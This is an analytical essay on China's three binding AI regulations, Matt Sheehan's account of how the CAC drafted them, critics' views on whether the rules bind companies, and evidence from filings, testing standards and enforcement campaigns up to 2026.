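# Are China's AI regulations real policy? Matt Sheehan's argument and its critics

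## The three regulations and the dispute about them

Between December 2021 and July 2023, the Chinese government issued three binding regulations on artificial intelligence, among the earliest and most detailed anywhere. They govern recommendation algorithms (the software that decides what users of news, video or shopping apps see next), "deep synthesis" (a Chinese regulatory term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio or video), and generative AI services such as chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted all three. Foreign observers disagree about whether the rules are real policy. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, has argued since January 2022 that they are.

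Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, objects to two habits in foreign commentary. The first is dismissing the rules as "meaningless pieces of paper" because Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party can disregard them whenever they like. Sheehan attributes this view to analysts and policymakers in general. The second habit is using the rules as a political prop, and his example is Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate. When Schumer announced plans in 2023 to regulate AI, he called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a geopolitical adversary "write the rules of the road". Sheehan grants that each position has some basis in reality, but he complains that people who hold either one rarely read the regulations.

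Schumer assumes that Beijing wants to set rules for the world, which Sheehan thinks is mostly a mistake. He ranks control over information, and the political stability that depends on it, as Beijing's overriding motive. The social and economic effects of AI on people in China rank second, and the wish to lead the world in the technology itself ranks third. Leading the world in *governing* AI is only a "nice-to-have". His best evidence is what Beijing chose to regulate. Recommendation algorithms barely figured in international debates about AI governance, nobody outside China used the term "deep synthesis", and the recommendation-algorithm rules do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Chinese advisers also described going first as a burden, because they had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, which was running late. Advisers might say that anyway, but a bid for global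 rule-making would not easily explain the odd choice of targets.

The "pieces of paper" view is harder to answer because Sheehan accepts part of its premise. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) concedes that the rules give Chinese citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state (the party and the government together). No one in this dispute thinks the rules constrain the party, so the open question is whether they constrain anyone else.

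### The regulator

The CAC is an unusual body to put in charge of a technology. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), it began in 2011 as an office within the propaganda system, set up to manage online content and punish websites that broke the rules. In 2014 the leadership merged it with the office of a new party group on cybersecurity, which Xi chaired. Since 2018 it has been directly under the party's Central Committee as "a single institution with two nameplates", one for the party and one for the state. In 2022 its director was also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its authority beyond content to cybersecurity, data security and privacy.

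The CAC can hurt a company. In July 2021 it opened a security review of the ride-hailing firm DiDi, two days after DiDi had raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market, and a year later it fined the firm $1.2 billion. It withheld the full decision on national security grounds, which left other companies guessing at the precise legal basis. A sceptic can fairly cite this case because the CAC had great power, but it was much less clear that written rules governed how the CAC used it.

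The CAC publishes draft AI regulations in its own name, then brings in other ministries to sign the final versions. Adding signatories spreads responsibility for enforcement and placates possible rivals.

| Regulation | Draft | Signed | In force | Signatories besides the CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Industry and Information Technology; Public Security; Market Regulation |
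| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Industry and Information Technology; Public Security |
| Generative AI (interim measures) | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Development and Reform; Education; Science and Technology; Industry and Information Technology; Public Security; Radio and Television |

### What the rules require

The recommendation-algorithm rules begin with political requirements. In the *Translation* by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), Article 6 says providers must "vigorously disseminate positive energy", and Article 11 requires them to set up manual intervention so that front pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows show material in line with "mainstream value orientations". News services may carry only news from outlets within a range the state defines.

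The regulation also gives users the right to turn off personalised recommendations, delete the tags an app has attached to them, and receive an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Platforms that dispatch workers, such as food-delivery apps, must protect those workers' pay and rest. Sellers may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. Within ten working days of launch, any service that can sway public opinion must file details of its algorithm with the CAC, in what has become known as the algorithm registry.

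The penalties are small and uneven. A company that breaches the user-rights or filing articles and then refuses to correct itself faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) and a temporary order to stop updating its content. The articles on workers, pricing, positive energy and hot searches carry no fine of their own, so officials must rely on whatever penalties other laws provide. The CAC also removed the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final text.

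The deep synthesis rules are mixed in the same way. Under the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), providers must "adhere to the correct political direction", and nobody may use their services to make fake news or harm the image of the nation. Providers must also mark everything their users generate, and add a conspicuous label where the result might mislead the public, as with a cloned voice or a swapped face. Nobody may remove the labels. If a tool edits faces or voices, its provider must prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. Providers must verify every user's real identity before letting them publish.

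The CAC and its two co-signatories finished the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules technically covered ChatGPT, since their list of deep synthesis technologies includes "question-and-answer dialogues". But officials had written them with deepfakes in mind, and Sheehan gives two reasons why the CAC began drafting new rules almost at once: a label that works on a faked video does little about the problems of machine-written text, and the existing rules applied only to services delivered over the internet.

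The draft that followed in April 2023 was severe. It would have made providers ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no company training a model on text scraped from millions of websites could promise. The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), asks only for "effective measures" to increase those qualities. The Library of Congress (2023), in *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*, records other retreats: the final version dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan and a requirement that users register their real identities. (The second change may matter less than it seems to, because the deep synthesis rules, with their own identity checks, still apply to much the same services.)

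The surviving requirements again combine political controls with protections for individuals. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep their models from producing content that incites subversion or separatism. The same article requires them to take measures against discrimination based on race, sex, age, faith or health. They may not collect unnecessary personal information. They must label images and video under the deep synthesis rules, and services that can sway public opinion need a security assessment and a registry filing. Article 2 limits these requirements to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company or laboratory that develops and uses a model without offering it to the public.

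Two people could come away from these regulations with opposite impressions, depending on which articles they quote. Article 6 of the recommendation rules reads as censorship law, while Article 20, on delivery workers, reads as something close to labour law. Several provisions don't fit neatly into either category. Checking users' identities helps to catch fraudsters but also helps the police find critics, and the effect of a ban on fake news depends on who decides what is fake.

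The CAC and three other agencies have since issued *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites the recommendation and deep synthesis rules among its legal bases. The Methods require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. This is modest evidence against the "pieces of paper" view, since the CAC evidently regards the older rules as something to extend.

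### The Carnegie papers

Sheehan (2022) first made his case in a short commentary, *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, days after the CAC signed the recommendation-algorithm rules. There he argued against a slightly different dismissal, that the new initiatives were a "fig leaf" over China's use of AI for mass surveillance. He compared three bodies then competing to shape AI policy. The science ministry favoured ethical principles that companies would apply to themselves, a think tank under the industry ministry was developing tests and certificates for "trustworthy AI", and the CAC was writing binding rules. Sheehan judged the CAC the strongest of the three.

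In his July 2023 paper, Sheehan set out a method he called reverse engineering, which splits a finished regulation into its terms and requirements and traces each one back through a "policy funnel" to whoever first proposed it. He announced a series of three papers. Carnegie published the first on 10 July 2023, the date on the final generative AI measures, so it describes the April draft. A note added later describes the final version as "significantly less restrictive". The second paper, *Tracing the Roots*, followed in February 2024 and applied the method to the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. In it, Sheehan promised a third paper on the debates behind the generative AI measures.

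That third paper seems never to have come out. Sheehan's website lists *Tracing the Roots* among his selected work but no successor, and the page for the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* features no later instalment. Both lists are selective, so they could have left the paper out, but nearly three years have passed.

The closest substitute is *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, July 2025). Scott Singer is a Carnegie fellow who works on the governance of the most advanced AI and convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts. He and Sheehan co-direct the China AI Initiative. Their paper spends a couple of paragraphs on how the generative AI measures were softened. It credits Chinese scholars who held roundtables and published proposed changes, and companies, particularly Baidu, that lobbied quietly. This account is much less detailed than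 the clause-by-clause tracing of the other two regulations.

It also explains Chinese policy differently. In the earlier papers, Sheehan stressed the role of mid-level officials, academics and journalists, and played down orders from the top. Singer and Sheehan instead describe a cycle in which the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels behind. Both accounts can be true if the leadership's confidence determines how strict a rule may be and the lower-level actors supply its content. But a reader who knows only the 2024 paper would probably underestimate how much China's AI policy depends on the party's confidence.

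The argument has since entered an American debate. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, draws on China's experience under the line "Beijing regulated AI—and then Chinese AI companies took off." This has some force against the view that any regulation must cripple an industry. It does little to refute the sceptics, though, because Chinese companies would also have taken off if the rules had never constrained them.

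### Three meanings of "substantive"

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims that someone might make by calling these regulations substantive, or real policy.

One claim is that the regulations have traceable origins in policy debate, meaning that particular people argued for particular clauses for reasons we can reconstruct. The evidence consists of state media articles, differences between drafts and final texts, and the recollections of advisers who took part. Showing this would refute the idea that the rules are mere decoration or the whim of one man. It would not show that anyone obeys them, since a clause that came out of real debate can still go unenforced.

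A separate claim is that the rules change what companies do. Testing it requires knowing which features companies added or removed, which products regulators held back, and what happened to firms that broke the rules. Singer and Sheehan give a mixed assessment of the first two regulations. Platforms added switches for turning off recommendations, but many provisions, including those on "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The complaint that the rules are "just censorship" is irrelevant to this claim, because a censorship rule can strictly limit what a company does.

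The last claim is that the regulations reduce serious risks from AI. For researchers in frontier AI safety, that means catastrophic harm from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. To support this claim, the requirements must address those dangers, and companies must comply with them. By Singer and Sheehan's account, "AI safety" in China meant mostly content control until about the end of 2022, and experts close to the government took up catastrophic risks in growing numbers only after that. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that such concerns were becoming a higher priority for Beijing but were still tied to geopolitical competition. The text of the generative AI measures gives the claim little support, because Article 2 exempts a model that stays inside the laboratory, however capable it is. The "security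 assessment" in Article 17 is ambiguous evidence because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". An assessment of a chatbot's *anquan* may mainly cover what it tells users about political topics such as Taiwan.

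## Sheehan's case that the rules can be traced to their sources

Sheehan has put most of his effort into the claim about origins. Reverse engineering depends on finding terms and clauses distinctive enough to trace. For a term such as "algorithmic recommendation", Sheehan searches state newspapers for early uses and treats the number of later uses as a rough measure of the party's interest. For a clause, he compares the public draft with the final version and checks which ministries joined between the two. He infers which bureau of the CAC led the drafting from which office collected public comments. He also spoke to advisers who took part. He wants to use the method to predict as well as explain, since anyone who knows where past clauses came from can watch the same places for new ones.

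### The policy funnel

Sheehan pictures the route from event to regulation as a funnel with four layers. The top layer is events and conditions, such as a new technology, a new business model or a weak economy. The second is Xi Jinping's views and party ideology, which determine whether officials see an event as a problem, and what sort of problem. The third is the "world of ideas", where scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue about solutions. The bottom layer is the bureaucracy, which turns some of those arguments into clauses.

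The funnel is tidier than the process Sheehan describes, in which proposals "pinball" up and down between layers. A funnel that allows movement in any direction fits almost any history, so it works better as a checklist of places to look than as a theory. Evidence could, however, disprove his claim that most of the activity behind these rules took place in the lower two layers, and that Xi set a direction without managing the details.

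Sheehan's evidence that Xi did not direct the AI rules himself is mostly the absence of signs that he did. State media often credit Xi when he directs a policy himself, and they did not do so here. The rules also lack the uncompromising quality of policies he took over personally, such as the "zero COVID" lockdowns. Sheehan accepts that Xi micromanages some things. Xi commented on plans to crack down on private tutoring and decided to cancel the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company. But on AI, Sheehan points to a 2018 speech in which Xi said the technology must be safe (or secure), reliable and controllable, and left others to work out what that meant.

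The state media's silence is decent evidence, given how they usually behave, though it doesn't rule out private instructions. The argument from tone is weaker, because the April 2023 draft on generative AI was about as uncompromising as a regulation can be, yet Sheehan does not attribute it to Xi.

Xi has also become more visible on AI since Sheehan wrote. The five-year plan published in March 2026 calls for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in language that closely follows Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. In July 2026 Xi attended the country's biggest AI conference for the first time. A judgement about 2021–2023 may therefore not hold for 2026, although none of this shows Xi choosing specific provisions.

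### Toutiao and the recommendation rules

Before late 2016, state media mentioned recommendation algorithms only every couple of months, usually in passing. Then the articles multiplied, and several attacked Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao used software to choose stories according to each reader's interests, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was not a media company, did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values.

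The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied within weeks. In an editorial on 23 December, it argued, without naming Toutiao, that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 the newspaper's website published three articles on consecutive days accusing such apps of spreading vulgar content, shutting readers in an "information cocoon" and harming creators. The last article also called on the government to improve its regulations.

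Officials punished the company before they had a dedicated rule to cite. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, who then replaced the app's default social news feed with one promoting the party's account of events. The following April the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently closed another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. Zhang apologised in public.

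The slower work began in 2019, when the CAC asked an industry alliance, run in practice by a think tank under the industry ministry, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with companies and academics, drafted a self-discipline pledge and wrote technical requirements, which by 2020 had become a certificate for news recommendation systems. In December 2019 the CAC also issued broad rules on online content, telling platforms to intervene manually in their lists of hot topics and top searches. A year later the party's Central Committee published a five-year outline for law-making that included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of internet problems. The CAC released its draft regulation in August 2021.

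This is the best documented of Sheehan's traces. Nearly every stage has a dated public step, and the rule about hot-topic lists was in force, in cruder form, two years before it became Article 11. But the trace gives little support to the view that the rules grew from below, because the party's own newspaper started the campaign, over the party's power to choose the headlines. Sheehan reads the Central Committee's outline as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years claiming the subject and then got it onto the leadership's list. It is equally plausible that the leadership gave an order and the CAC carried it out. The committee's work in 2019 favours Sheehan a little, since it shows the regulator preparing before the Central Committee had asked for anything in public.

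### The delivery workers

Article 20 of the same regulation covers workers whose hours and pay are set by algorithms, a subject with no obvious connection to the CAC's job. Sheehan traces the article to food delivery. By 2020 about six million people in China delivered meals, nearly all for Meituan or Ele.me, whose algorithms assigned orders, set deadlines and calculated pay. The companies competed by shortening delivery times. Labour sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years studying the drivers.

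In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long exposé, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described drivers running red lights and riding against traffic to meet deadlines, and some of them dying. The article went viral. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers offer to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of leeway, but many commentators said the companies were passing their own problem to customers. State media joined the criticism.

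In July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by the CAC and the market regulator, told delivery companies to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's August draft included the worker provisions.

Here Sheehan has testimony as well as a sequence of dates. Advisers involved in the drafting told him that the *Renwu* article and the anger it provoked were the reason for the provisions. That is good evidence that the article mattered. It leaves open how directly it mattered, because by August the State Council had already spoken on the same algorithms, and the CAC may simply have been following its lead. (Sheehan's paper muddles the order slightly. It discusses Article 20 among the changes between the draft and the final text, then says that the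 draft already contained it.)

The timing was also lucky, because Xi was promoting "common prosperity", a campaign against inequality that helped justify a crackdown on the big technology companies. Drivers had been striking over their conditions for years before the article, and police had often detained the leaders. The CAC, which monitors online discussion, took some account of public anger, but workers who organised over the same grievances were jailed.

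### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

Chinese officials began to worry about faked video in 2019. That February an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face onto another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. Within two months a subcommittee of the legislature had proposed that the civil code ban such fabrications. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store, and in November the CAC issued hurried rules on AI-made audio and video. Nearly all the early articles in state media cited American research and used a Chinese translation of "deepfake". The Central Committee used the same term in December 2020.

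The draft regulation the CAC published in January 2022 used the term "deep synthesis" throughout. Sheehan found no use of that term in state media before May 2020, when Tencent Research Institute published a report on AI-generated content. Tencent owns WeChat, streaming platforms, a film studio and some of the world's most successful games, so it had a lot to lose from a rule that treated all synthetic media as fakery. In the report, the institute called "deepfake" an unscientific label that stigmatised the technology, offered "deep synthesis" as a neutral one, and asked governments not to rush.

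Sheehan calls the term's path from the report into the draft "a mystery". Tencent's government relations staff may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked up a phrase already in circulation. The summary of his paper is bolder, describing technology companies as "successfully nudging" regulators towards the new word. A search of newspapers can't show what people said in meetings. The change is still interesting because the CAC dropped the Central Committee's own word, which a regulator merely copying out orders would have had no reason to do.

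If Tencent did persuade the CAC, its report may also have exposed more of the technology to regulation. The report described many kinds of AI-generated content besides face-swapping to show how useful the technology could be, and the regulation covers much the same range, including text. Sheehan allows that officials may have been planning a broad rule anyway.

### The retreat on generative AI

Companies and scholars fought over the April 2023 draft on generative AI, which set demands for training data and required a model's output to be "true and accurate". No developer could promise that, because language models regularly produce fluent but false text. Baidu, which lobbied against the draft, had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users only a month earlier. The final version, released in July, was softer.

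Comparing a draft with the final text three months later, with objections published in between, is a better test of influence than tracing a word's first appearance. Singer and Sheehan say the July version reflected many of the experts' suggestions, but they don't match particular suggestions to particular changes.

The leadership also had economic reasons to soften the draft, which could explain the changes even if no scholar had criticised it. China's economy was weak, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent that June. American controls on chip exports, in force since October 2022, seemed to threaten the whole industry, and ChatGPT had convinced leaders that Chinese companies were behind. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the final measures directly after the CAC.

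A later case suggests that some softening is routine. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on AI "companions", chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. The final version of April 2026 covered fewer services and no longer required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). It was stricter on children, banning virtual partners for minors completely. The CAC seems to have relaxed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet.

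### Sources and causes

Sheehan cannot see most of the drafting. By his own account, a regulation passes through the CAC's other bureaus and then through other ministries before the public sees a draft, so comparing the public draft with the final text misses two rounds of bargaining. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Sheehan spoke to some of them, but he doesn't name them or say how many he spoke to, and advisers have some interest in saying that regulators listen to people like them.

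Sheehan's evidence is also stronger for some rules than for others. The ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices was not in the August 2021 draft but appeared in the final text, which the market regulator had by then co-signed. Sheehan credits the clause to that agency, which seems the most likely source. For the algorithm registry he offers two possible sources, a law professor's 2016 proposal and a New York City directory that one expert mentioned during consultations, and he can't choose between them. A resemblance between a clause and an earlier source doesn't prove influence, because two people may have had the same fairly obvious idea.

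A deeper problem is that starting with finished regulations finds the proposals that succeeded and misses the ones that failed. We can't tell how much influence scholars or journalists have without knowing how often they asked for something and got nothing. In the cases Sheehan follows, the outsiders who succeeded were asking for things that suited the leadership at the time, which were discipline for the platforms in 2021 and room for industry in 2023. He has no case in which outsiders won against the leadership's wishes, and he says himself that policy actors would not entertain such a proposal.

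So the traces are good evidence that people well below Xi, some of them outside the government, supplied much of the rules' content. They are much weaker evidence that those people caused China to regulate AI or decided how strict the rules would be.

### The four eras

In 2025, Singer and Sheehan addressed the strictness of the rules. They trace a cycle of control through four periods and argue that the leadership's technological confidence and the state of the economy drive it.

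| Period | Leadership's view of Chinese AI | Economic growth | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | About 6.5% a year | Minimal |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Recommendation and deep synthesis rules |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softened generative AI measures |
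| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | At the frontier, after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Unsettled, with signs of tightening |

The elements of this model were already present in 2023, when Sheehan listed China's standing in AI and its growth prospects among the influences on the generative AI rules. But the model gives top leaders a larger role than Sheehan did in 2024, when he wrote that Xi and other top leaders "have not been the key players". In the 2025 paper, scholars and companies still argue for a softer rule, but they get one because the leadership has become willing to give up some control. This account of 2023 seems more believable, and it gives the lower layers less influence than the 2024 paper suggested.

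The model has problems of its own. Singer and Sheehan say that confidence and growth moved together until 2025, but in their own chronology the first period combines steady growth with a sense of being behind. The crackdown starts in 2020, the year the pandemic cut growth to 2.3 per cent. The CAC also blocked Toutiao in the middle of the period of "minimal" regulation. Confidence fits the record better than growth does, but a decent fit is not hard to get with four periods and an explanation devised afterwards.

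A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the new five-year plan suggests a simpler pattern, in which the state tolerates uncertainty until a problem becomes visible and politically salient, and can then intervene sharply. That would explain the Toutiao and delivery-driver cases without having to read the leadership's mood.

Events in 2026 have not settled the matter. The CAC softened its companion rules in April. At the end of June, a State Council meeting called for better AI testing and certification systems. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controls on the release of new models. Singer and Sheehan's model could fit either development, because its two factors now have opposing effects.

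### The forecast of a national AI law

Sheehan wrote in his 2023 paper that a draft of a comprehensive national AI law "could be released in late 2023 or 2024", followed by six to eighteen months of revision. He based this on the State Council's announcement in June 2023 that it would start preparing such a law, and on China's earlier regulation of the internet, where years of narrow rules preceded the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. He also warned that there was no firm deadline.

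For a while he looked right. The law firm Akin Gump reported in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the State Council intended to submit a draft to the legislature that year. But the only drafts the public saw came from academics. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated one of them as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). It resembles a bill but is marked "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars".

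The official version of the law had made little progress. In the *February 2025* issue of the *NPC Observer* newsletter on China's legislature, Changhao (2025) reported that the science ministry was leading the work and had a "framework draft". The legislature had made the law a research project in its five-year plan and a backup project for 2024. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan wrote that China had delayed the law and was adjusting its existing rules instead. The legislature made one such adjustment when it amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the article sets no detailed obligations for companies.

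The preface to the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 says that comprehensive AI legislation "will be accelerated", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But none of the fourteen bills the plan lists for submission this year, or the 28 more in preparation, is an AI law. In April, scholars at Nanjing University published another expert draft, while two articles in state media argued against a unified law, partly because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. On 3 November an official of the planning agency again promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

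The forecast was therefore wrong about the date, by nearly two years so far, but may still be right about the law. Sheehan did better on smaller matters. He expected further narrow regulations in the meantime, and the CAC has since issued rules on labelling and on AI companions. He also thought the science ministry might gain influence as regulators turned to the underlying technology, and by early 2025 it was leading the work on the law. His method helped him identify the likely participants and the kind of rule they would produce. It helped him much less in predicting when the State Council and the legislature, which had not taken part in the earlier regulations, would be ready to act.

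## Whether the rules bind companies: the sceptics' case and the evidence

Sceptics give three different reasons for doubting that China's AI rules amount to much, and it is hard to hold all three at once.

Some think the rules are real but amount to censorship. Matt Petit, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes a mild version of this argument in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues. He writes that the CAC demands safety evaluations before release and "(crucially) political alignment", which leaves Chinese models with "politically motivated blind spots". Sheehan concedes much of this. In June 2026 he described the main goal of the generative AI measures as keeping public models within the state's controls on information.

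Others hold the view that Sheehan set out to answer, that the rules are only "pieces of paper" because the party can ignore them. The party can, but that doesn't mean companies can. A better argument would be that the CAC never needed the rules. It blocked downloads of Toutiao in 2018 without a regulation on algorithms to cite, so the later regulation may only have formalised a power that officials already had.

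Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, has made the most developed sceptical case that China is lenient on purpose. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023), she argued that the government was "actively seeking to bolster" the industry. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she added that the generative AI measures "offer little protective value to the Chinese public". In her account, they mainly signal state support for AI's growth and coordinate the ministries, local governments and companies expected to bring it about. The state is reluctant to impose strict rules because it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American chip controls and a weak economy made it more reluctant. Zhang warns that regulation could lag until there are accidents "and even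 disasters".

The censorship objection and the paper objection contradict each other, because the rules can censor chatbots only if the companies running them comply. A sceptic could still hold both by arguing that the political articles bind companies while the articles protecting users exist only on paper. Zhang could accept that division, since she thinks China regulated AI early mainly because it feared losing control over public discourse. This combined position is the one worth testing. If it is right, companies will work hard on political answers and neglect nearly everything else.

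### How the algorithm registry became a licence

The Chinese government keeps registries of construction projects, published books and the colour of each car. Most only create a record. The CAC's algorithm registry also began as only a record, whichever of Sheehan's two possible sources inspired it.

One source is Liu Deliang, a legal academic who called for a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through a Baidu search advertisement. Liu argued that without a registry, neither regulators nor the public could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. The other is New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies, which includes a model that assesses teachers by comparing their pupils' results with predicted ones. The public entries in the two systems look alike, but the New York directory helps citizens monitor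 their government, while the Chinese registry covers private companies and gives the state far more information than it gives the public.

A company must file the algorithm's name and type, where it is used, and a security self-assessment. Sheehan found a user manual on the registry's website that shows the CAC also asks for more, including whether the data contain biometric or identity information and a list of every dataset used in training. The CAC keeps most of this private to protect trade secrets. It's not clear how much officials could do with the information at first. Companies were unsure who had to file, and the first batch of filings, published in August 2022, included an app that recommends parenting tips. At one meeting reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors because the officials understood so little of the technical detail.

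In 2023, officials began withholding acceptance of registry filings until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security, although the generative AI measures had not changed the filing procedure. The CAC was therefore stricter than its own text, which counts against the objection that the rules exist only on paper. It also reflects poorly on the rule of law, since companies had to meet a standard that nobody had yet written down. Even Zhang calls the security assessment a licensing requirement and says China was the only country to have one, which is hard to reconcile with her account of leniency.

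### One chatbot's route to the public

A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot built on its own model needs two filings, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Fangda Partners, in *Cybersecurity 2026*. These are the algorithm filing and a separate generative AI filing, which goes through the CAC's provincial office.

Before applying, the company has to test its training data and its model's answers. The generative AI measures require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" but don't specify how to measure them, so TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, devised the tests. Its October 2023 draft required each training dataset to contain less than 4 per cent objectionable content. It also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse to answer, so a company couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. The committee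 later dropped a proposed blacklist of data sources, according to *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI.

The company then asks the model thousands of questions, on subjects ranging from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. By Sheehan's account in June 2026, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be "correct". Singer and Sheehan suggest that the party might tolerate some failures because a chatbot that gives a wrong answer about Tiananmen has, in the party's view, misled one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

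In the early days, some companies waited several months for an answer, while others looked at the requirements and moved into industrial applications instead. A company that gets approval must display the model's name and filing number in its app. Specialised CAC teams have also audited companies' compliance, concentrating on politically sensitive questions. A developer who connects an app to somebody else's approved model only needs to register with the local CAC office.

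Months of delay and abandoned products are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies can ignore the rules. But Sheehan does not name or count the companies affected. The audits also fit the combined sceptical position quite well, because officials seem to check most carefully where the party's interests are at stake. The standard can be lenient when only users' interests are at stake. Ding notes, for example, that it lets companies train on users' conversations by default if users can reach the opt-out setting within four clicks.

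### Filings and penalties

The number of approved services has grown every year. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) totals for 2023 and 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total for 2025. The latest figure comes from the CAC's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

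| Date | Generative AI services filed, in total | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 238 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 446 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 497 |

Another 955 apps and features that use an already approved model had registered with local offices by the end of October.

Singer and Sheehan take the acceleration up to 2024 as a sign that the government felt increasingly able to control what models produce. It could equally mean that companies had learned to pass the tests, or that officials had stopped checking carefully. The totals cover only services that completed the process, so they can't show which explanation is right. Nobody outside the CAC can work out a pass rate, because outsiders don't know how many services applied, gave up or were turned down.

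Penalties provide a little more evidence. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against "chaos" in AI applications, whose targets included unfiled models and unlabelled AI content. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They had also taken down nine open-source datasets. Huawei's app store now checks an app's filing and labels.

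The second phase was mostly about content. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports 5.61 million items removed and action against 49,000 accounts. The examples include fake footage of disasters, celebrities' faces on other people's bodies, disturbing cartoons involving children, and vulgar AI remakes of classic novels. A regulator in a democracy would worry about some of these, but probably not the remakes. None of the examples is open political dissent, but the CAC picks them for publicity and is unlikely to publicize criticism it has removed.

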